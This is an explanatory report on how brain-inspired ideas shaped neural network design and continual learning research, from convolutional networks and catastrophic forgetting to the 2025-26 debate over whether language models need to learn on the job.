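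Krizhevsky and colleagues credit the people who developed convolutional networks but call the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Computing power mattered too, as training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Within a few years Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were using such networks widely. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, bringing it close to that of humans on still photographs.

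### The Vision Transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) revealed the drawback that Krizhevsky and colleagues had predicted eight years earlier. It applied the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to images with almost no changes. The resulting Vision Transformer cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a sentence, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares. In each layer, the network computes how much every square should draw on every other one, however far apart they are. It has to learn from examples which squares belong together, whereas a convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring parts of an image do.

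The Vision Transformer lagged behind convolutional networks on smaller datasets but overtook them when its developers pretrained it on very large ones. This fits the expected trade-off between capacity and data. The assumption built into convolutional networks greatly reduces what they have to learn when examples are scarce, but with very many examples it mainly rules out solutions that might have worked better.

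The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing biological structure, because the transformer also adds direct links between distant parts of the picture, which may explain some of its success. Its design also still partly relies on the assumption, since cutting a picture into squares groups neighbouring pixels and the network processes every square with the same weights.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also report that their network needed substantially less computing power to train than the best convolutional networks. Convolution did save computation in the older LeNet-5, whose first layer needs about 118,000 multiplications per image, while a fully connected layer would need 4.8 million. So the case that convolution saves data is stronger than the case that it saves computation, because that saving depends on the alternative and the hardware.

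### More accurate, less like the brain

A network with a layout taken from the visual cortex does not necessarily recognise objects the way people do. People go by shape. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. Its top answer for a cat with the skin of an elephant was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64 per cent, and no cat was among its top three answers.

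Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same design on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so that texture no longer identified the object. The network learned to rely on shape, and it also became more accurate and more robust. The earlier reliance on texture had come from the training pictures, and copying the cortex's wiring had not prevented it.

Nevertheless, for some years it looked as though better networks would be more brain-like. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and others found that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, which monkeys and people use to recognise objects. More accurate networks matched the neurons better. Linsley, Feng and Serre show in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) that this trend has ended.

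In the usual test, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. They fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then check how well it predicts the responses to the rest. Up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best accounted for about half of the variation in them. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on a second set of recordings and found the same reversal. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

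They also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that show what the object is, and compared the marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's answer. The match peaked at about half of the variation, then fell steeply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks. A network that recognises an object by a watermark can score very well but fail on a picture without one, and a user will not predict that failure by imagining what might confuse a person.

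These are correlations across networks that differ in many ways, and Linsley and colleagues could not find any design choice that explained the differences among the most accurate ones. The brain data also come from a few experiments on monkeys. Still, three separate datasets show the same turn. It does not follow that accurate networks have to be unlike people. When the researchers rewarded networks during training for using the parts of a picture that people had marked, the networks came to match both human choices and monkey neurons better. (They developed this method themselves, so an independent test would be welcome.)

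Linsley and colleagues still want vision scientists to study brain-like wiring, especially to narrow down the possible models when data are scarce. But they suspect that a less constrained network could learn the same strategies from suitable data, and they would now rather imitate what an animal sees as it grows up than build in its anatomy. The record from LeNet-5 to the Vision Transformer similarly suggests that constraints taken from biology help engineers most when they have few examples and slow computers, and that engineers need to recheck the value of those constraints whenever either condition changes.

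## Catastrophic forgetting: a research problem defined by comparison with human memory

LeNet-5, AlexNet and the Vision Transformer learned from a fixed collection of images that stayed available throughout training. People learn one thing after another and may never see the earlier material again. Researchers on continual learning want machines to gain new knowledge and skills without losing the old ones, and they usually take people as the standard. In *Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning*, Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues (2024) describe the field's goal as closing the gap between humans and neural networks in this kind of learning.

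Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write the goal as a sum. A network with weights *θ* meets tasks 1 to *T* in order, and training should minimise its total loss over all of them:

*L*₁(*θ*) + *L*₂(*θ*) + … + *L*ₜ(*θ*), where the last term is the loss on task *T*

The difficulty is that the training program has only the current task's examples, plus perhaps a few saved from earlier ones. Researchers also hope that learning one task will help with others. Someone who knows Spanish will find Italian easier (forward transfer), and learning Italian may improve their Spanish (backward transfer).

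A learning system needs plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. A language model with frozen weights is perfectly stable, but its weights have no plasticity. A lookup table has both, because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it cannot answer a question that nobody has stored. Neural networks can often answer new questions because many examples share the same weights. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, identifies this sharing as the root cause of catastrophic forgetting.

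### The arithmetic experiment

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the problem could be, using a small network that they taught to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) repeated the experiment and described the set-up in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* The network had 28 input units, 50 units in the middle and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of twelve, so consecutive digits, such as 1 and 2, shared two units. The plus sign switched on one more unit, so "1 + 3" switched on seven inputs, and "2 + 3" switched on six of those seven.

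McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on sums containing a one until it made no mistakes, then only on sums containing a two. After one pass through the twos, its score on the ones had fallen from 100 per cent to 57, and after two passes to 30. By about the tenth pass it was 1 per cent, French reports, and after 15 the network got none right.

The network was big enough to learn all the sums, and it did when McCloskey and Cohen trained it on them together in random order. A network with two weights shows why the order matters. Suppose it predicts *a* × *x*₁ + *b* × *x*₂ and starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. It correctly predicts 2 for an old example in which both inputs are 1. In a new example, *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is 0 and the answer is 0. Training on the new example alone lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* has no effect when its input is 0. The network now outputs 1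 for the old example instead of 2. The weights *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would fit both examples, and training that alternates between them produces those weights.

### People as the standard

An engineer who only needed a machine that adds could have solved the problem by shuffling the sums. But McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether such networks could model human memory, so they also tried one on a task for which Barnes and Underwood had published human data in 1959. People in that experiment learned a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". Then they learned a second list with the same syllables and different adjectives. Every so often, the experimenters asked them for the old adjectives again.

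*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) shows the two sets of results side by side. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it when they had stopped improving on the second. The network had lost practically all of the first list before it got any item on the second list right.

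This comparison made forgetting count as a defect. French explicitly argues that because people forget gradually, a plausible model of human cognition should too. That standard is fair for a theory of memory, but it matters for engineering only if the old examples are gone or too numerous to repeat. This is a much more pressing worry for a language model than for a model learning a few dozen sums.

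Hetherington and Seidenberg thought that McCloskey and Cohen had misjudged the human side of the comparison, because children do not practise the ones to perfection and then never meet them again. They also doubted that the network had lost as much as its answers suggested. In their replication, the number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five (averages over several runs). But once they put the ones back into training, the score rose from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 in three passes and 97.5 in five. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, which were new to it and equally hard, so some trace of the old sums must have survived in the weights. Psychologists call this savings. It makes the word "catastrophic" less apt, but only slightly, since French reports that later work found deeper forgetting in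 some cases.

People also suffer interference from other learning, which is the major cause of human forgetting according to the handbook chapter *Interference Theory*. *Starting to add worse* describes a human counterpart to the arithmetic experiment. Third-graders, fifth-graders and adults did simple additions and multiplications, and learning to multiply interfered with adding, most of all in the younger children. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people who learned arm movements showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune under others.

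French also describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds after, then 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had changed to 8, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. The adding network showed a very similar difference between separate and mixed training.

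So Chen and colleagues are describing people at their best when they write that the human brain acquires new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting of earlier skills. The 1959 experiment tested only memory for lists of word pairs over a short period. Its results were a reasonable standard for a network learning similar lists, but they do not show that people keep everything they learn.

### Complementary learning systems

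McClelland and colleagues used the networks' failure to explain how damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, affects memory. People with this damage have great trouble forming new memories of facts and events. They often also lose memories from the weeks, months or even years before the damage, while older ones seem intact. They can still learn some skills by practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

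Experiments on animals suggest that the older memories had in some sense moved. In two of the studies that McClelland and colleagues review, rats performed at chance if surgeons damaged their hippocampus within a day of learning. Rats that had the same operation after a longer delay performed much better, which could not have happened if memories simply faded with time.

The theory that McClelland and colleagues built on this evidence, complementary learning systems theory, gives the brain two places to learn:

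1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version of it by making big changes to the connections among a small number of cells. Because few cells are active at once, different experiences overlap little.
2. Later, a fragment of the experience can revive the whole pattern in the hippocampus, which sends it back to the neocortex. This also happens without a cue, for instance during sleep or reminiscence.
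3. Each return changes the connections in the neocortex slightly. Other memories return in between, so the new one gets mixed in with the old.
4. After enough repetitions the neocortex can produce the memory without help from the hippocampus.

The repeated return of stored patterns is called replay, and the gradual transfer it causes is called consolidation. In people, consolidation can take 15 years or more. To explain why it is so slow, McClelland and colleagues used a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about eight plants and animals.

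The network learned the facts gradually, in mixed order, and came to represent similar things in similar ways. Rumelhart had found that this helped the network generalize to new cases. In an example from McClelland and colleagues, they taught the network only that a sparrow is a bird, and it then gave correct answers about every other property shared by the robin and the canary, the two birds it had already been trained on.

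They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin over and over by itself, the network learned it fast, but began to treat other animals, and to some degree plants, as though they too swam and could not fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, learning took longer but did hardly any harm to what the network had already learned. On this account, the neocortex has to learn slowly because it extracts what many experiences have in common, and it needs the hippocampus to store single events in the meantime.

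Several people tried instead to give every item its own weights. McClelland and colleagues reply, citing French's earlier work, that reducing overlap also reduces the sharing that let the network answer questions about the sparrow.

The simulations show that a brain organised like this would have an advantage, but they don't show that brains are organised like this. McClelland and colleagues say the simulations are not detailed models of neurons. Most of the independent support comes from the amnesia data, and in 1999 French still listed it as an open question whether the brain needs two systems to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), who updated the theory, say it drew on earlier ideas of David Marr. Hassabis later used Marr's three questions about any intelligent system as a guide to borrowing from the brain.

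### Replay

Engineers have tried three kinds of remedy, of which replay is closest to the theory. The training program keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones, which is enough to prevent forgetting in the two-weight network above. The remedy did not depend on the theory, since psychologists had tested it on networks by 1990, several years before McClelland and colleagues published.

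Complementary learning systems theory influenced later systems, including DQN, an Atari player that stored moments of its own games in a memory buffer and trained on them. Research & Development World quotes Dharshan Kumaran of DeepMind as saying that the theory inspired the buffer. Training on the moments in mixed order keeps a run of similar ones from dominating what the network learns. The buffer only loosely resembles the hippocampus, because it stores exact records and does not learn.

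In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way to replay old learning without keeping any of the original examples. He fed random inputs to a trained network and recorded its outputs. Although the network had never seen these inputs, the pairs roughly captured what it had learned, and he mixed them with the new examples in later training. French reports that this greatly reduced forgetting, though it worked less well than replaying the original examples. Robins later explored whether the sleeping brain does something similar, and French asked whether it might happen in REM sleep, the phase in which people dream most vividly.

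Sorrenti and colleagues' image recognition system takes the comparison with sleep furthest. In its wake phase, the network adapts quickly to a new task, with some layers frozen, and saves examples in a short-term store. In the first part of its sleep phase, it trains on those examples together with older ones from a long-term store. In the second part, which stands for REM sleep, it "dreams" by training on a separate collection of images unrelated to the task. The system did better than earlier methods on three image datasets, and every phase contributed. But the dreaming is ordinary training, and more varied images might well help a network for reasons unrelated to dreaming, so the result supports the procedure more than it supports the comparison with sleep.

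### Penalties on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017 in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, keeps no examples. They took the idea from evidence that some connections in a mouse's brain grow stronger when it learns a skill and then stay that way. In their method, training on a new task B can still change every weight, but pays a price for changing those that mattered for the old task A:

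L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. For each weight, the sum includes the squared difference between its current value, θᵢ, and its value at the end of task A, marked with a star. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the network's outputs on task A are to that weight. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

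Take a single weight that ended task A at 0, and suppose that the loss on task B is (θ − 1)², so that B alone would move it to 1. With λ = 1, the total is

(θ − 1)² + (F/2)θ²

which is smallest at θ = 2/(2 + F). If the weight was important for the old task, with F = 8, training stops at 0.2. If it hardly mattered, with F = 0.1, training takes it to about 0.95, nearly all the way. The method thus puts new learning into the weights that the old task can spare.

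The method needs little storage, roughly two extra numbers per weight. But its penalty assumes that the old task's loss rises smoothly around the old solution, and F describes the loss only near that solution. French had warned years earlier of "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights ruins what the network has learned. After many tasks, there may also be few weights left that no earlier task needs, and then the program has to give up either stability or plasticity.

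### Added capacity

The remaining remedy uses different parts of a network for different tasks. The program either freezes the old weights and adds a module for each task, or selects a different subset of a large fixed network for each. Chen and colleagues say these designs could almost eliminate forgetting. However, the network may keep growing, and knowledge transfers less easily from one task to the next because the tasks no longer share the weights that would carry it. In the simplest designs, somebody also has to specify which module to use.

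Some early psychological models used this principle, assigning unfamiliar input to unused units. Like the complementary systems theory, the principle keeps new learning apart from old, but it leaves out the step in which the neocortex gradually combines them.

### Tests that questioned the programme

The comparison with living learners also attracted public money. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme that funded work on systems that keep learning while in use and research into how animals do this. Papers on forgetting multiplied, and most measured progress on short sequences of image-recognition tasks.

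Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias showed in *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning* (2019) how much results depended on the information given to the network during testing and the choice it had to make. They split the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trained networks on one pair after another. When the network was given the pair a digit came from, elastic weight consolidation scored about 99 per cent, compared with about 87 for a network with no protection against forgetting. When the network was not given the pair and had to classify the digit only as the first or second of its pair, the method scored about 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50. When the network had to identify the digit from all ten, the method scored about 20 per cent, the same as a network that recognises only the last pair. A method that replayed generated images scored about 91 per cent on this last test.

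A person who has learned ten digits can name any of them without a hint. By the field's own standard of human memory, the version of the test that gave a hint, on which elastic weight consolidation appeared to work well, was the wrong one. Sorrenti and colleagues, who work in the field, also call its typical benchmarks unrealistic.

In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania went further with a method they named GDumb. It saves some examples as they arrive, keeping an equal number from each category. Before each test, it discards any earlier network and trains a new one from scratch on the saved examples alone. It has no mechanism against forgetting and does no continual learning in any ordinary sense. Yet it matched or beat specialised methods on many of the benchmarks researchers had been using to compare them.

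The usual reply is that storing data and retraining are not always possible. Chen and colleagues point out that privacy rules may forbid keeping the data, and that retraining a large language model from scratch for every update costs far too much. Both points are correct, and the cost objection is decisive for large models. But the privacy objection applies equally to any specialised method that stores examples for replay. Neither objection explains why methods built for the benchmarks did worse on them than such a crude method. The more likely explanation is that the benchmarks were small enough for a few saved examples to carry most of the information, so they hardly tested continual learning.

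### Networks that stop learning

Most of this research measured whether networks kept old abilities and assumed they could keep acquiring new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested that assumption in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart two categories of ImageNet pictures, and measured only how well the networks learned each new task. Accuracy fell from as high as 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a network without middle layers achieves.

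Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random weights, and it kept the networks able to learn. A method can score perfectly on tests of forgetting and still fail at continual learning if the network loses its ability to learn new tasks. The experiments used networks that were small by current standards and had learned thousands of unrelated tasks in a row, so we cannot infer from them how soon, if at all, ordinary updates would cause the same problem in a large language model.

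### Since then

Interest has moved from small image networks to language models, which have already learned a great deal before developers continue their pretraining on new text. Chen and colleagues still name the loss of general abilities as the main risk of this continued pretraining. French describes simulations from 1993 in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared once a network had first trained on a random sample from a subject with regular patterns. Forgetting disappeared because later examples resembled what the network had already learned, but new material for a language model often lacks that resemblance.

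They find that no single remedy is best. Replay remains competitive for continued pretraining, despite the storage it needs, while added modules and hybrids of several methods suit fine-tuning better. This is their qualitative judgement of the literature, as no common experiment compared the methods. Google has since tried networks whose parts change at different speeds, an approach that clearly draws on theories of memory, but Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, told IBM's own publication that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

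Language models also reveal a weakness in the definition of the goal. The sum of losses at the start of this section treats every old task as worth keeping. This is sensible for arithmetic, where 1 + 3 is always 4, but not for the name of a country's president or instructions that a developer has since withdrawn. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem for human preferences, and want models to reweight old lessons that conflict with new ones instead of treating all old lessons as equally reusable. A model that keeps learning therefore has to forget some things on purpose, but the benchmarks that grew out of the 1989 experiment do not reward this.

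## How continual learning became a priority for language models

Most research on forgetting compared networks with people learning word lists, sums or digits. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (June 2025), who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, compared language models with employees instead and argued that models would not replace most office workers until they could learn on the job. He later defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge work. Patel's essay is the most popular on his site. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay that cites it, reports that researchers often name continual learning first when they list what is still missing for AGI.

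### The comparison with an employee

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped to draft essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what his audience liked. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
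2. A released model does not improve this way. A user can keep rewriting its instructions, but whatever it picks up in one session is gone in the next.
3. Longer context and written notes cannot make up for this, because much of what a worker learns does not survive being turned into text.
4. Today's models therefore cannot do most office jobs, however many single tasks they can do. If progress stopped, Patel guessed, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

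Patel supports the third step with an imaginary music school. A student tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No set of notes, however long, would make this work. Patel also describes a real case from his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can replace a long session with a summary to free up space. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement that had taken some effort, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

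Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added the case of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the difficulty, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and training a model for those slides and then again for the next small task would cost more than it saved. A person can learn such things from a few remarks by a colleague.

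The second step is correct about the weights. The first is plausible, though it rests largely on one employer's experience. The argument depends mostly on the third, which the saxophone example makes look stronger than it is. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that nobody can learn by reading, whereas much office work already consists of reading and writing. Patel makes an exception for software engineering for this reason.

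### Retrieval, notes and adapters

Developers can already give a frozen model new information in several ways. In retrieval, software searches a database of documents outside the model for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context window, as happens when ChatGPT searches the web. Software can also save notes from past sessions, such as facts about the user or a summary of the work, and add them to the context window later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview, explains that Claude's apparent memory of its users works this way.

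Retrieval fails when nobody has written the answer down. Kevin Li, a co-founder of the start-up Devotion AI Labs, gave Tech.eu the example of a company with five data sources that contradict each other. The finance team knows which one to trust but hasn't written it down, so a model can't retrieve the answer even with access to all five.

An adapter does change what the model has learned, by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones frozen. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a network has a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

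*W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The product is the same size as *W*, so the program can add the two together, but training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*, which is 256 times fewer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Somebody still has to decide which adapter to use when, as with the added modules in older research on forgetting.

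Sources differ somewhat on how much an adapter can hold. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but would not turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes work by John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 he found that LoRA did as well as adjusting all the weights in most fine-tuning, and that a single column and row could be enough for reinforcement learning. Both may be right, since most fine-tuning changes a model far less than teaching it a new trade would.

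### Do the workarounds suffice?

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In this report's terms, he was predicting human-level performance without a human-like mechanism. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone whether or not it matters. He also thinks that existing models are already AGI, so he and Dwarkesh Patel disagree partly about what "AGI" means.

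The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He expects models to transform the economy even if they stay at roughly their mid-2025 level, because people would rearrange work around what the models can do. His best point builds on Patel's observation that a model's suggestions for an essay became good once Patel had rewritten a paragraph or so himself. Mowshowitz suggests collecting a set of such rewrites and putting them into the context at the start of every session. For the improvement lost in Claude Code, he says a programmer can write the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for each other. He adds that employers spend years and a great deal of senior staff time on training people, and that hardly anyone has yet put comparable effort into an AI tool.

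His answer to the saxophone example is weaker. He says that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play it. No doubt he could, but then a person would have solved the problem for the machine, and Patel's complaint was that it isn't practical to do this for every small part of every job.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful and that office work would not be automated on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Machines are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but Greenblatt regarded these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's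 podcast tools, and that no company had yet made this easy.

Greenblatt also doubted that models must match human learning before they can automate AI research. He estimated that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. A machine that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He thought developers were more likely to automate AI research first, by brute effort, with models that still learned less efficiently than people.

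Patel finds this order of events "super implausible". In his December essay he asks how an automated researcher that lacks a child's ability to learn could discover a method that people have failed to find for most of a century. He also cites the laboratories' spending as evidence. They pay for thousands of practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or a spreadsheet, and he sees little point in this if models will soon learn such skills at work. He concedes that it has some value, because teaching a skill to every copy at once is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. The argument is stronger for skills specific to one company, which the laboratories cannot teach in advance.

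### Why not a longer context?

An employee may need six months to become productive. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives two reasons why fitting six months of work into a model's context window would not substitute for that time.

One is memory. As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) so that later tokens can refer back to it. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, Patel puts this store at 320 kilobytes per token. Pretraining leaves much less behind. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it keeps on average

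70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

or about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens of context would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights themselves.

Patel calls this a difference in the amount of information stored, but that overstates the gap. The model computes the store from the text using fixed weights, so the store can hold no more information than the text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits. By that measure, the gap is at most about 230-fold. The store still takes up a lot of memory, although Patel points out that researchers have several working methods for compressing it.

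His other reason is that human learning compresses experience, which he says helps people to generalise. Someone who can recall tables of random numbers years later may struggle with metaphor and abstraction. He adds that people have no separation between what they have learned and what they currently have in mind. This claim fits badly with complementary learning systems theory, in which the brain has a fast memory store and a slow one. But a released language model does lack the step of consolidating memories into a slow store.

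Putting experience into the weights has its own difficulty, because gradient descent needs far more examples than in-context learning does. Patel's example of a system that does learn after release is the autocomplete in Cursor, a program for writing code. It learns from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which suggested edits programmers accept. A single user produces far less data than that in a week.

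He thinks on-policy self-distillation may help. It uses the same model twice:

1. The "teacher" has a whole working session in its context. The "student" has only the next task.
2. The student attempts the task. For each token it writes, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to the possible next tokens.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

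Suppose an editor has spent the session deleting exclamation marks. At the end of a sentence, the teacher might give an exclamation mark a probability of 1 per cent and the student 20 per cent, and training would lower the student's probability. The student learns the preference without memorising the session. This method corrects the student at every token and needs no checkable answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But it can only pass on what the teacher picked up in context, and once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities for the following tokens become less useful. Patel does not report the result that matters most for continual learning, a trial in which a model went through months of such updates and kept its other abilities.

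A more speculative idea of his is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises in it. The program EfficientZero does something like this with Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. An office is much harder to simulate. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton reject training on simulations that engineers have built. Javed said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that agents should instead learn from simulators they make themselves, because they can correct these from experience.

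Anthropic apparently uses "dreaming" to mean something else. Leaked source code for Claude Code mentioned an upcoming feature by that name, and Patel guesses that it will have the model write text files for itself, without changing its weights. In the image-recognition system of Sorrenti and colleagues, "dreaming" meant training on a separate set of pictures. The word therefore covers three different procedures. Names like this describe what a developer hopes a feature will do for the user, so buyers have to ask how it works.

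### The prediction for 2026

Patel soon had support from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever told him in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He also said that the idea of AGI had "overshot the target", in a passage reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). He argued that a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would rather think of a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is a great student. This changes what researchers take from people. Sutskever replaces the older goal of a machine that could already do every job with one that could learn any of them, which is close to what Sutton had been asking for.

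Anthropic's staff were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports both remarks. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei also questioned whether continual learning was needed. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Patel asked about Sutton's view that machines will come to learn as people do, and Amodei replied that there was an interesting puzzle there but that it probably didn't matter. This is a separate claim from his earlier one, since continual learning could be unnecessary even if it proves difficult.

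| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | by January 2026 | solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster | June 2025 | even odds by the end of 2028, because automated research will speed everything up |
| Patel | June 2025 | even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Patel | December 2025 | something that laboratories call continual learning in 2026, human level perhaps 5 to 10 years later |
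| Dupoux and colleagues | March 2026 | fully autonomous, broad learners "probably decades away" |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different things. Kokotajlo expected weekly fine-tuning on data from real jobs as an early, clumsy version of continual learning. Douglas might accept that as continual learning, but Dupoux and colleagues certainly would not.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, no public evidence shows that Douglas's prediction has come true. In July, Founder Park wrote that no team had fully achieved a cycle in which a released model acts, learns from the result and updates its weights accordingly. In August, Patel still described working continual learning as a future development in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In December, Tech.eu reported, in an article about a start-up that sells a remedy, that the reasoning models companies use have to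 be guided repeatedly, like new employees. A laboratory may have made progress it has not released, and "satisfying" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the prediction has been met.

Patel's December forecast has held up better. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which Founder Park describes as its first model aimed at continual learning, and the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab released Macaron V1, which it says supports continual learning natively. Macaron V1 has four adapters, for conversation, agent work, programming and interface design, on top of a frozen model of 744 billion weights. Developers add a skill by training another adapter, a useful method that Mowshowitz had listed a year earlier as one of several workarounds.

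Tech.eu also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives in which 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent saw any contribution to their company's earnings. Patel's theory would explain the gap. Slow reorganisation would also explain it, though Patel dismisses that as an excuse, while Mowshowitz takes it for granted. The survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

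### Learning like a child

Patel wants a model that picks up a job from a few months of work. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik want one that needs no engineers to teach it at all, and they look to infants for the design. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer something similar. A human-level learner would have to collect its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was facing and absorb the result without losing old knowledge, none of which anyone had yet demonstrated. (Google's Nested Learning, which gives a network fast-changing and slow-changing parts, probably just made it forget a little less, in his view.)

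Dupoux and colleagues call learning by observation System A. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces, apparently just from looking at what is around them. The closest equivalent in AI is language model pretraining, in which a model learns to predict data it did not choose. This kind of learning works well with huge amounts of data, but it provides no way to choose what to observe next and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations.

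System B learns by acting. Infants roll and crawl before they walk, although the adults they watch do neither. Reinforcement learning is the machine version, and its weakness is that it needs a very large number of attempts. System A could help by giving System B a compact description of its surroundings and a forecast of what an action will do, so that System B can plan instead of trying everything. In return, System B could collect useful data for System A by turning the camera toward the objects System A predicts worst, or by picking them up.

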